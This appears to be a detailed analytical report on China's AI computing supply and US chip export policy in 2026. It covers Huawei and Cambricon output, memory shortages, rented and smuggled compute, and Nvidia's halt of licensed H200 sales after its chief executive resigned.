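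The current committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Lutnick will first have to explain the licences to a Republican chairman. If the defence bill fails or loses its chip provisions, the next version will come from a Congress with less reason to describe it as Trump's own policy.

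## What Chinese companies use instead of licensed H200s

Chinese companies get most of their AI computing power from Chinese chips and from American chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that they can use the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s in total, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. An H200 has the same computing power as an H100, so Nvidia's licensed sales of roughly 67,000 to 89,000 H200s between July and October 2026 added 2 to 3% to that total.

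The table gives the number of H200s that would match each source's computing power. The rows cannot be added, because some cover a year's production and others cover chips accumulated over several years. The figures also do not account for differences in memory and software, which matter a great deal in practice.

| Source | Equivalent in H200s | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Ascend chips | 880,000 | Production in 2026 |
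| Cambricon's chips | 100,000–350,000 | Production in 2026 |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards | 45,000–90,000 | Cards that the three largest buyers may get, mostly in 2027 |
| Computing power rented abroad | 670,000–9,000,000 | What Chinese companies could be using |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | Total to the end of 2025 |
| Licensed H200s | 67,000–89,000 | Sales from late July to late October 2026 |

### Chinese chipmakers' output

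The research firm TrendForce forecast that Chinese chip suppliers would take 56% of the country's AI server market in 2026, up from 46% in 2025 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would take another 23%. Foreign suppliers' share would fall from 34% to 21%.

The internet companies' 23% share presumably includes chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit. Baidu and others also design chips, so 23% is only an upper limit on T-Head's share. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) lists T-Head with Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon among the companies gaining most from new data centres.

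Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said its Ascend chips had probably overtaken Nvidia's in China, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). He based this on the figures Huawei could collect, which he did not give. He also said Huawei was far from meeting demand at home, and urged its suppliers to work faster and make more.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice the 800,000 it made in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the combined computing power of 880,000 H200s. McGuire's estimate implies a similar figure of 915,000. Epoch AI's figure is less than 4% of the computing power it expects Nvidia to ship in the year.

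Huawei's own 2025 plan was a more modest output of up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including some from its inventory, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each current Ascend chip contains two, so the plan would have supplied about 800,000 chips. Huawei has since moved to smaller dies, which may explain part of the increase.

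Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. JP Morgan analysts expected its manufacturer to supply only 300,000 to 350,000 large, unpackaged chips, according to 3DTested. Cambricon's next flagship, the 690, reportedly has two dies, so 300,000 might yield as few as 150,000 finished products. If every chip were a 690, Cambricon's output would match 100,000 to 350,000 H200s. The top of that range is probably too high, because Cambricon is still selling the weaker 590.

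Smaller chipmakers are important to some buyers. Iluvatar CoreX has doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and gave ByteDance some chips it had set aside for its own use, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Huawei and Cambricon supply ByteDance with more chips than Iluvatar does. Reuters first reported the Iluvatar order in June and said the chips were mainly for inference, to support the growth of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, according to Guancha's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*.

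### Performance and price

Huawei's main products in 2026 are the older Ascend 910C and two versions of the new Ascend 950. The 950PR and 950DT have the same computing circuits but different memory. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of output and performance with the prices that Reuters reported in September:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
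| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 8,000 | 1.6 | Over $11,900 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | About 12,500 | 3.2 | Over $16,400 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 8,000 | 4.0 | Over $37,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | – | 15,832 | 4.8 | About $27,000 |

The 910C's total processing performance (TPP) is inferred from Epoch AI's total for all three chips. Oddly, it is higher than that of the newer 950, which has half the H200's computing power.

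Cambricon's 690 looks stronger, judging by its reported specifications. Sealand Securities, a Chinese broker cited by Guancha, puts it at more than 700 TFLOPS at 16 bits. That gives it a TPP of at least 11,200, or 71% of the H200's.

The 950DT is the only Ascend chip in the table that comes close to the H200's memory bandwidth. At the 250,000 yuan price indicated in September, it would cost about 2.7 times as much per unit of computing power as an H200 at $27,000. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000 and concluded that the 950DT might match Nvidia's B300 on memory bandwidth per dollar. At the September price, it would offer little more than half as much.

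Of the cheaper Ascend chips, the 950PR costs somewhat less per unit of computing power than an H200, and the 910C less still. Their prices have also risen since the start of the year, when a 950PR sold for around 60,000 yuan and a 910C for around 90,000. At those earlier prices, the output Epoch AI estimates for the two chips would bring in about $12.5 billion. That is close to the $12 billion Huawei expected from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. This suggests that Huawei was not counting on many 950DTs.

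### Limits on manufacturing

Most of Huawei's dies now come from SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. US controls keep SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC, Nvidia's manufacturer in Taiwan, uses to print the finest features. SMIC must use older machines and expose some layers several times, which is slower and makes errors more likely. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's process for Nvidia's next generation of chips fits 224 million.

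A single flaw can ruin a die, and larger dies are more likely to contain one. If flaws fall at random, the share of good dies is approximately:

share of good dies = e^(−flaws per cm² × die area in cm²)

Huawei reduced the size of each die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. Assuming, for illustration, 0.2 flaws per square centimetre, the share of good dies would rise from 26% to 45%. More dies also fit on each wafer, so each wafer would yield nearly three times as many finished chips. Each chip would be less powerful, but the wafer's total computing power would still rise by about 80%.

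SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. At that pace, if Huawei decided in January to make more chips, it could not deliver them until around September.

Analysts disagree about whether SMIC is still the main constraint. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC would soon stop being a constraint. It expected SMIC to be able to process about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and Huawei's Ascend chips to need no more than 20,000 of them. But Huawei's phone chips are made in the same factories. According to Huxiu, Richard Yu, who runs the phone business, said in September 2026 that China's advanced chipmaking capacity still could not keep up with demand.

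### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

The more immediate shortage is probably of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked on top of each other right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. The stacks are difficult to make, and SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market.

Chinese companies bought more than 10 million HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that this stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and will run out in 2026. Chinese chipmakers have increasingly bought HBM on the grey market, where it typically costs several times what foreign buyers pay, according to Reuters. Memory makes up much of the cost of an AI chip, so memory dealers probably receive most of the extra money from Chinese chipmakers' price increases.

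Huawei has dealt with the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by making half its 2026 chips without it. The 950PR appears to use something closer to the memory in phones and laptops, which Chinese factories can make in quantity. Huawei can then save its HBM for the 950DT.

Epoch AI expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC to supply enough HBM for about 240,000 950DTs in 2026, and smuggled HBM to provide for another 80,000. These estimates look optimistic. Xu said in the autumn that large 950DT systems were still in testing, with volume supply due at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume production in late November, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.

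If Huawei finished no 950DTs in 2026, its output for the year would fall to the equivalent of about 720,000 H200s. It would still have plenty of chips for some kinds of inference, but far fewer of the ones it designed for training.

CXMT may ease the shortage later. SemiAnalysis expects the company to go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that even then, Huawei could make the equivalent of only about a million H200s a year with Chinese HBM, because other Chinese chip designers want the memory too.

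### Why Chinese chips suit inference better than training

Inference is easier to divide up than training. A company can run separate copies of a model on small groups of chips, and no copy has to wait for another. If a chip fails, a few users have to resend their questions. Engineers can also adapt a finished model to new hardware once and then use it for months.

Even a single answer involves two kinds of work. When a user sends a long document, the chips first process the whole text at once. This stage, called prefill, needs a lot of computing power but little memory bandwidth. The chips then generate the answer in a stage called decode, which depends on bandwidth. The 950PR is meant for prefill. If it ran decode for a 70-gigabyte model, its bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second would limit it to about 23 tokens per second for one user, compared with 68 on an H200.

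In training, thousands of chips work on one model. After each step they exchange their corrections to the weights, and no chip can start the next step until the slowest have finished. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a run on 10,000 chips will have a failure about every four or five hours, and each time the engineers have to replace the chip and resume from a saved copy. Training software therefore has to handle communication and breakdowns well, as well as the calculations.

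Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips at full speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent. By September Huawei had installed more than 1,000 systems of 910C chips, according to Huxiu. Huawei's next system is supposed to link 8,192 chips, but not all of them at full speed, so congestion may slow data travelling between distant chips. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's most competitive area but points out that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge them.

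#### Models trained on Ascend chips

Huawei has shown that training on Ascend is possible. In May 2025 it reported that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. It said the model performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1 and that the chips did useful work at 30% of their theoretical peak speed. Large training runs typically reach 40%, but Pangu is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token to only a few parts of the model. This usually lowers the figure because the chips have to exchange more data.

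Huawei designed the chips, wrote their software and built the model, so its success does not show that a customer could do the same. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes such difficulties largely to Huawei's CANN software, which it considers years behind Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA.

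On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published a set of software components for Ascend, including a version of DeepGEMM, its matrix multiplication library, with the same programming interface as the Nvidia version. Developers can keep much of their code because the library handles the differences between chips. They still have to test and tune each model on the new hardware, but each company that uses the components reduces the work for the next one.

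Huawei's 950DT could make training on Chinese chips more common in 2027 if the company can get enough memory for it. Li reports that in July 2026 Nvidia's chips still led in training the most capable models.

### Weaker Nvidia cards

Chinese companies can also buy Nvidia chips that are weak enough to need no special licence. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards for over $35 billion, or about $11,400 each (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). Nvidia designed the card for powerful desktop computers, but the buyers want it mainly for inference.

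The card's TPP is presumably below the full-licence threshold of 4,800, which would give it at most 30% of the H200's computing power. If so, the three companies were willing to pay at least $37,600 for as much computing power as one H200 provides, about 40% more than the reported price of an H200. They may have valued a card that does not depend on a US licence, or needed any cards they could get.

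One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had warned its partners that it might fill only 5 to 10% of orders for the cards. The three companies would then receive 150,000 to 300,000 cards, equivalent to no more than 45,000 to 90,000 H200s. Another source said Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027, while Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million in total. Commercial deliveries are due to begin in the first quarter of 2027.

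By early November the orders had reached $70 billion, according to Bloomberg's sources, and Nvidia would deliver only "some tens of thousands" of cards over the next few months, or about 1% of the orders (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*). The estimate of 5 to 10% may be higher because it covers a longer period. Nvidia has to divide its share of TSMC's capacity between these cards and its Rubin chips, and two of Reuters' sources expected Rubin to get much of it.

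The orders show that Chinese companies' expectations have changed. A year earlier, they showed little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they hoped Washington would allow something better. Beijing also banned imports of that card, and could do the same with the RTX Pro 5500.

### Computing power rented abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a Blackwell chip can rent one in a foreign data centre. Because the chip never enters mainland China, the company also does not need Beijing's import approval.

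Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent this way. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million. The estimate starts from the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that large American cloud companies own, about 80% of the world's total, and subtracts what American AI developers rent. Cloud companies do not publish how much of the rest goes to Chinese customers, and may not track it.

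The true figure is probably much nearer the lower bound. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million includes rented chips, and even the top of its range, 4.8 million, is far below 9 million. But even the lower bound would provide more than seven times the computing power of Nvidia's licensed H200 sales.

Renting has disadvantages. The owner can end the contract, prices change, and Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad. The American government can also intervene, as it did with the November 2026 rule on chips for foreign data centres. It could do so again under the proposed Remote Access Security Act.

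### Purchases through foreign subsidiaries

Some of the rented chips reached their data centres through subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The best-documented case is Aivres, a Californian server maker that belongs to the Chinese group Inspur. Its Blackwell computers served ByteDance and Alibaba from Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to the region, including more than $3 billion of Blackwell computers. Its reporters drew on thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and contracts, according to Pao.

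The United States put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 but did not list Aivres. The list applied only to the companies it named, so a legally separate subsidiary could keep buying from American suppliers. The control on listed companies' subsidiaries would have closed this gap, but Washington suspended it under the October 2025 trade truce, which left the route open during the last months covered by the newspaper's investigation.

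As a rough estimate, $3 billion would buy 60,000 Blackwell chips if each cost $50,000 with its share of the server. If they performed like B200s, they would match about 136,000 H200s, more than Nvidia appears to have sold to China under licence.

Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said the company sells only to well-known partners, who work with it to ensure sales comply with US rules. Aivres may well have complied, which is why critics call the case a loophole rather than smuggling. BIS's May 2026 clarification about Chinese-owned companies abroad does not settle the matter when someone else owns the data centre that receives the servers.

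### Smuggled and resold chips

Chinese companies also buy Nvidia chips that dealers import in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China this way by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

The lower end of the range rests on fairly direct evidence. Court cases and press investigations account for diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. The rest is an allowance for chips that investigators have missed, which are hard to estimate in any illegal trade.

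In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* presents the gap of more than $3 billion as consistent with smuggling. Countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but seldom by a factor of six.

Individual prosecutions cover only a small part of this. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At $27,000 each, that would be about 5,900 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

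Prices suggest that unofficial supply fell well short of demand in 2026. The dealer's October price for an eight-chip H200 server was more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Per chip, that was about four times the reported official price. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan, according to AsiaOne, or about $380,000 per chip.

These are asking prices from one source, so they may overstate what buyers pay. But the dealer asked three times as much for an H200 as Huawei indicated for a 950DT, which has half the computing power and nearly the same memory bandwidth. If buyers accept that price difference, they are paying for Nvidia's software and for delivery now instead of next year.

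### What licensed H200s would add for one company

By ChinaTalk's estimate, a company with a tenth of China's computing power would have the equivalent of 280,000 H100s. Adding 10,000 H200s, the number ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly received, would increase that by less than 4%. Adding 100,000 would increase it by 36%, more than most of the other sources could provide in a year.

The H200s would add more to the company's training. Suppose it gets 40% of peak speed from H200s and 30% from Ascend chips, as Huawei did with Pangu. To match 10,000 H200s, it would need:

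10,000 × 15,832 × 0.4 ÷ (8,000 × 0.3) ≈ 26,000 Ascend 950DTs

These would cost nearly $1 billion at Huawei's indicated price, compared with $270 million for the H200s. A rich company could afford that if Huawei had the chips to sell. Matching 100,000 H200s would take about 264,000 950DTs, which is more than any single buyer could get and more than four fifths of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

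A Chinese company could use 10,000 H200s to test ideas and train mid-sized models, but they would not let it attempt anything it couldn't already. With 100,000, it could pass 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about 29 days. Renting about 44,000 B200s abroad would provide the same computing power, and was probably easier until November 2026.

An extra 10,000 H200s would add little inference capacity for a company that is buying Chinese chips by the hundred thousand, and Beijing would allow the H200s to be used only for training. But the company could follow that limit and still move its older Nvidia chips from training to inference, which might benefit its users.

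## Nvidia's China revenue and the halt of November 2026

Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 2% of its data-centre revenue. Before the US export controls, China accounted for about a quarter of the company's total sales. On 17 November Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping the chips, but gave no reason.

### China's share of Nvidia's sales

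Nvidia's annual reports divide its revenue by the customer's billing address:

| Fiscal year ending | Revenue billed to China and Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| January 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| January 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| January 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

BIS issued its first controls in October 2022. Over the four years in the table, Nvidia's revenue from China more than doubled, but China's share of its total revenue halved. Chinese companies were still buying the weakened chips Nvidia made for them, while American cloud companies were buying far more of the full-strength ones.

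The figures cover all products, including gaming cards. They exclude chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries, because Nvidia billed the owner of the data centre. They measure something different from Huang's claim that Nvidia once had 95% of the Chinese market, which was about its share of China's AI chips.

### The charge for unsold H20s

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20 chip. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about 12% of its data-centre revenue, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth.

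Nvidia also took a charge of $4.5 billion. Under American accounting rules, a company values unsold goods at what they cost or what it expects to get for them, whichever is lower. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, and customers elsewhere could buy better chips, so its unsold H20s were suddenly worth very little. Nvidia also orders wafers and memory months ahead, and the charge included components it had agreed to buy but no longer needed. It had warned investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but the final figure was lower because it reused some of the materials.

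The charge cut Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold, from about 71% to about 61% for the quarter.

In the next quarter Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers. It still billed about $2.8 billion to China, for gaming cards and other products that did not need a licence. In the quarter to October 2025 it sold about $50 million of H20s, or 0.1% of its data-centre revenue. That was most of the roughly $60 million it earned in total under the August 2025 licences.

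### The results of August and November 2026

Nvidia shipped its first licensed H200s in the quarter to 26 July 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that they made up less than 1% of that quarter's $89 billion in data-centre revenue.

One per cent would be $890 million, or about 33,000 chips at $27,000 each. That limit would cover all 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received by mid-August, which would have cost about $540 million. The true figure was probably much lower, since Kessler told Congress on 14 July that very few shipments had taken place. But the quarter had 12 days left, and Nvidia may have recorded some of the August deliveries then. If it did, its total licensed sales up to late October were somewhat higher than $2.4 billion.

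In August Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the following quarter and left out any data-centre computing sales to China. It actually earned $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, so the licensed sales to China made up:

$2.4 billion ÷ $107.6 billion ≈ 2.2%

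Sales to China accounted for nearly a third of the $7.8 billion by which Nvidia beat its forecast. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia had billed an average of $4.3 billion a quarter to China, including gaming cards. Licensed Hopper chips alone brought back more than half of that amount.

The effect on profit was small. At Nvidia's overall gross margin of 74.8%, sales of $2.4 billion would yield about $1.8 billion in gross profit, or about $1.2 billion if Nvidia paid a 25% duty on the full selling price and could not pass it on. Its net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion.

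Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, again excluding China. Its forecasts usually have a margin of 2% either way, which would be $2.6 billion here. A repeat of the October quarter's China sales would fit within that margin.

Nvidia had left China out of its August forecast too and then sold $2.4 billion of chips there. In November, however, it also said that shipments had stopped.

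### The cost of holding chips for China

Nvidia does not publish what an H200 costs to make. If each one cost $10,000, the roughly 500,000 it reportedly had in stock in August would have cost $5 billion.

Holding that many chips is expensive. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up $5 billion costs $250 million a year. Any chips that went through the United States on the way to Hong Kong would also have incurred the 25% duty, which Nvidia cannot reclaim. The chips also lose value as buyers move on to Blackwell and Rubin, although scarcity in China has recently raised their price there.

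Nvidia would have to write down the stock if it decided it could not sell it, as it did with the H20. It does not seem to have done so by October. A $5 billion charge would have cut the quarter's gross margin by 4.3 percentage points. Nvidia reported 74.8%, so if that figure included such a charge, the margin without it would have been about 79%, well above its usual mid-70s. Nvidia could still take a write-down in the current quarter if the halt looks permanent.

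#### Other buyers for the chips

In the quarter after the charge, a customer outside China bought about $650 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which let Nvidia reverse $180 million of the charge.

The H200 should be much easier to sell elsewhere, because it is a standard product that American companies already use. Large American data centres can import it without paying the 25% duty. Chips stored in Hong Kong would have to be flown out, but freight costs little compared with the chips themselves.

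The main problem is the price. By Khan and colleagues' estimate, an H200 gives about 70% as much training power per dollar as a B300, so Nvidia would have to cut its price by about 30% to match:

$27,000 × 0.7 = $18,900

Nvidia would then earn about $4 billion less on 500,000 chips than it would at the Chinese price, but it would still make a profit if they cost it $10,000 each. The inventory is therefore unlikely to become worthless, as most of the H20s nearly did. Nvidia might need to offer a bigger discount, because older chips use more electricity and space for the same work, and Rubin puts them further behind. It could make sense for Nvidia to wait a while for Beijing to change its mind, but the price it is likely to get elsewhere falls the longer it waits.

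Nvidia has more flexibility with chips it has not started producing. The H200 and Blackwell use closely related manufacturing processes at TSMC, and both need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. If Nvidia orders fewer H200s, it can use at least some of the freed capacity for newer chips.

### Huang's resignation and Kress's announcement

Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that Huang stepped down as chief executive early on Thursday 12 November, and that he had admitted an affair with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive.

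Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Johnson (2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion of chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have ended up in China (*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

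If the figure is right, those deals were worth five times as much as Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the October quarter. But nobody has alleged that Megaspeed handled the licensed H200s. Renting computing power to Chinese companies was generally considered legal at the time, so the suspicion of a crime depends on whether the chips physically went to China. Huang later testified that he did not believe they had.

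The scandal affected H200 sales to China mainly because Huang was their best-known advocate. He had lobbied Trump for months to allow them. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The reports about Alice Huang gave members of Congress a new reason to distrust that argument.

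The board made Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, interim chief executive. On 17 November, five days after Huang left, Kress told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China", according to a Reuters report reprinted by AsiaOne. She did not say whether the halt was permanent or when the last chips had shipped.

The wording covers the whole Hopper family, including both the H20 and the H200, but not the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that Chinese companies had ordered in huge numbers.

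On the same day, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Harvey Jones, the committee's newly appointed first chair, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). His remark suggests that the board was thinking about the US government, but it is too general to explain the halt.

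### The rule of 16 November

The US government released a new export rule the day before Kress spoke. The rule mainly concerns chips outside China, and it requires licences but does not ban any sale outright.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of them. US export law counts being aware that something is very likely as "knowledge", so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by choosing not to ask.

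Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of more than 12 million. In chips, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

A cluster of 758 H200s is small for an AI data centre. At 40% of peak speed, it would need more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations, the level at which California counts a model as "frontier". A Chinese company could still rent enough chips for ordinary business software or research without triggering the rule, but not enough to train a leading model.

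Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a cloud company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between linked sites. The rule also applies to chips that a data centre already has, so its owner or operator needs a licence if the data centre later begins to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews these applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which videos or products a user sees. This could matter a lot to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system.

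The rule makes several other changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that a chip designed by a customer in a restricted country is not a controlled AI chip.
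- BIS formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody ever enforced.

The rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published it in the Federal Register. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise, they "face future export restrictions". Tang wrote that the rule took effect immediately, while Inquisitr gave a date 90 days later.

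In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) said they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had openly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips, so the statement reads like an effort by BIS to make clear whose policy it was.

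#### What the rule could cost Nvidia

The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. Licensed H200 sales at the October quarter's rate would total $9.6 billion a year. By this estimate, Nvidia could lose about five or six times as much from the limits on renting as from the halt in H200 sales.

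The estimated loss is 8 to 12% of Nvidia's annual revenue at its current forecast of $130 billion a quarter. Kress told investors that overall revenue would not suffer, because customers were already waiting for newer chips such as Vera Rubin. This is plausible as long as other customers take up the supply, for example if a data centre in Texas buys chips that cannot go to one in Malaysia.

It is uncertain how much of Nvidia's business depends indirectly on China. Critics cited by Technopolis News put it at up to 20% of revenue, which would have been about $23 billion in the October quarter, nearly ten times the licensed sales. Technopolis News also reports that Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary had $104 billion of revenue in 2025, but this is poor evidence of where the chips went, because many international customers have their invoices handled in Singapore. In the year to January 2025, 18%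 of Nvidia's revenue was billed there, but shipments there accounted for less than 2%.

Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told reporters that foreign data centres might have to turn to other chipmakers to keep Chinese customers. AMD's comparable chips fall under the same US rule, so the data centres would mostly have to use Chinese chips. Huawei could not meet demand even in China in 2026, which makes a rapid switch unlikely.

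### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

The halt probably had more than one cause. By November China was admitting so few H200s that Nvidia had little left to ship, and Huang's departure gave its new leaders a reason to stop altogether. The dates support this reading but cannot prove it:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August | Nvidia leaves China out of its forecast |
| Early November | Reuters reports that Beijing is still withholding approval for large imports |
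| 12 November | Huang resigns |
| 16 November | BIS releases the rule on remote access |
| 17 November | Kress announces the halt and Nvidia announces the board committee |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect |

The table gives the date of Kress's announcement, but shipments may have stopped several weeks earlier. If the last chips left in October, neither Huang's resignation nor the new rule could have caused the halt.

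#### Withheld Chinese approvals

Of the four explanations, only China's restrictions were clearly already limiting sales. Large numbers of H200s were reportedly already stuck in Hong Kong, and Nvidia had no reason to send more. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Bessent's remark on 20 November about a "paucity of orders" is also consistent with this explanation.

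Beijing had restricted imports all year, but Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of chips between July and October, so something must have changed after that. Beijing may have approved a fixed number of chips for the summer, such as the batches of 10,000 for each large company, and approved no more once Nvidia had delivered them. Nvidia would then have stopped shipping without anyone deciding to halt shipments.

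If this was the whole explanation, it is slightly odd that Kress did not give it. Blaming Beijing would have been easy and popular in Washington. But Nvidia still hoped to sell billions of dollars of RTX Pro 5500 cards to Chinese companies, and Beijing could have blocked those sales too.

#### The new rule

The rule came out a day before Kress's announcement, and several news reports mentioned the two together. But BIS's summary of the rule lists no change to its policy on H200 sales to buyers in China. Those sales already needed a licence, and BIS still considers applications case by case. The rule also had not taken effect when Kress spoke.

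The new BIS requirement might have had an indirect effect, because it applies to data centres "wherever located", which read literally includes those in China. An H200 shipment to Alibaba could therefore need a licence for two reasons, and Nvidia's lawyers might have wanted to confirm that its existing licences covered both. A pause of a few weeks would be a reasonable precaution. However, Kress did not mention this problem, and it would not explain a long halt.

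It is also unclear whether the rule was a reaction to the scandal. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal, while the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), calls it "long-awaited". Officials could hardly have written a 132-page rule in the four days after Huang resigned, but they may have released it sooner because of the scandal.

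#### The change of leadership

Nvidia announced the halt at its first earnings call without Huang, on the same day it announced a new committee on export controls. Stopping shipments takes only an instruction, so five days was long enough. The new leaders also had a strong motive, because Congress was angry about Nvidia's dealings with China and the company could show that it had changed by giving up about 2% of its revenue.

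But Kress was not new to the company's China policy. As chief financial officer, Kress had worked under Huang for years and had presented the August forecast that left China out. It is quite possible that Nvidia had already decided to stop, or had run out of approved orders, and Kress simply had to report it.

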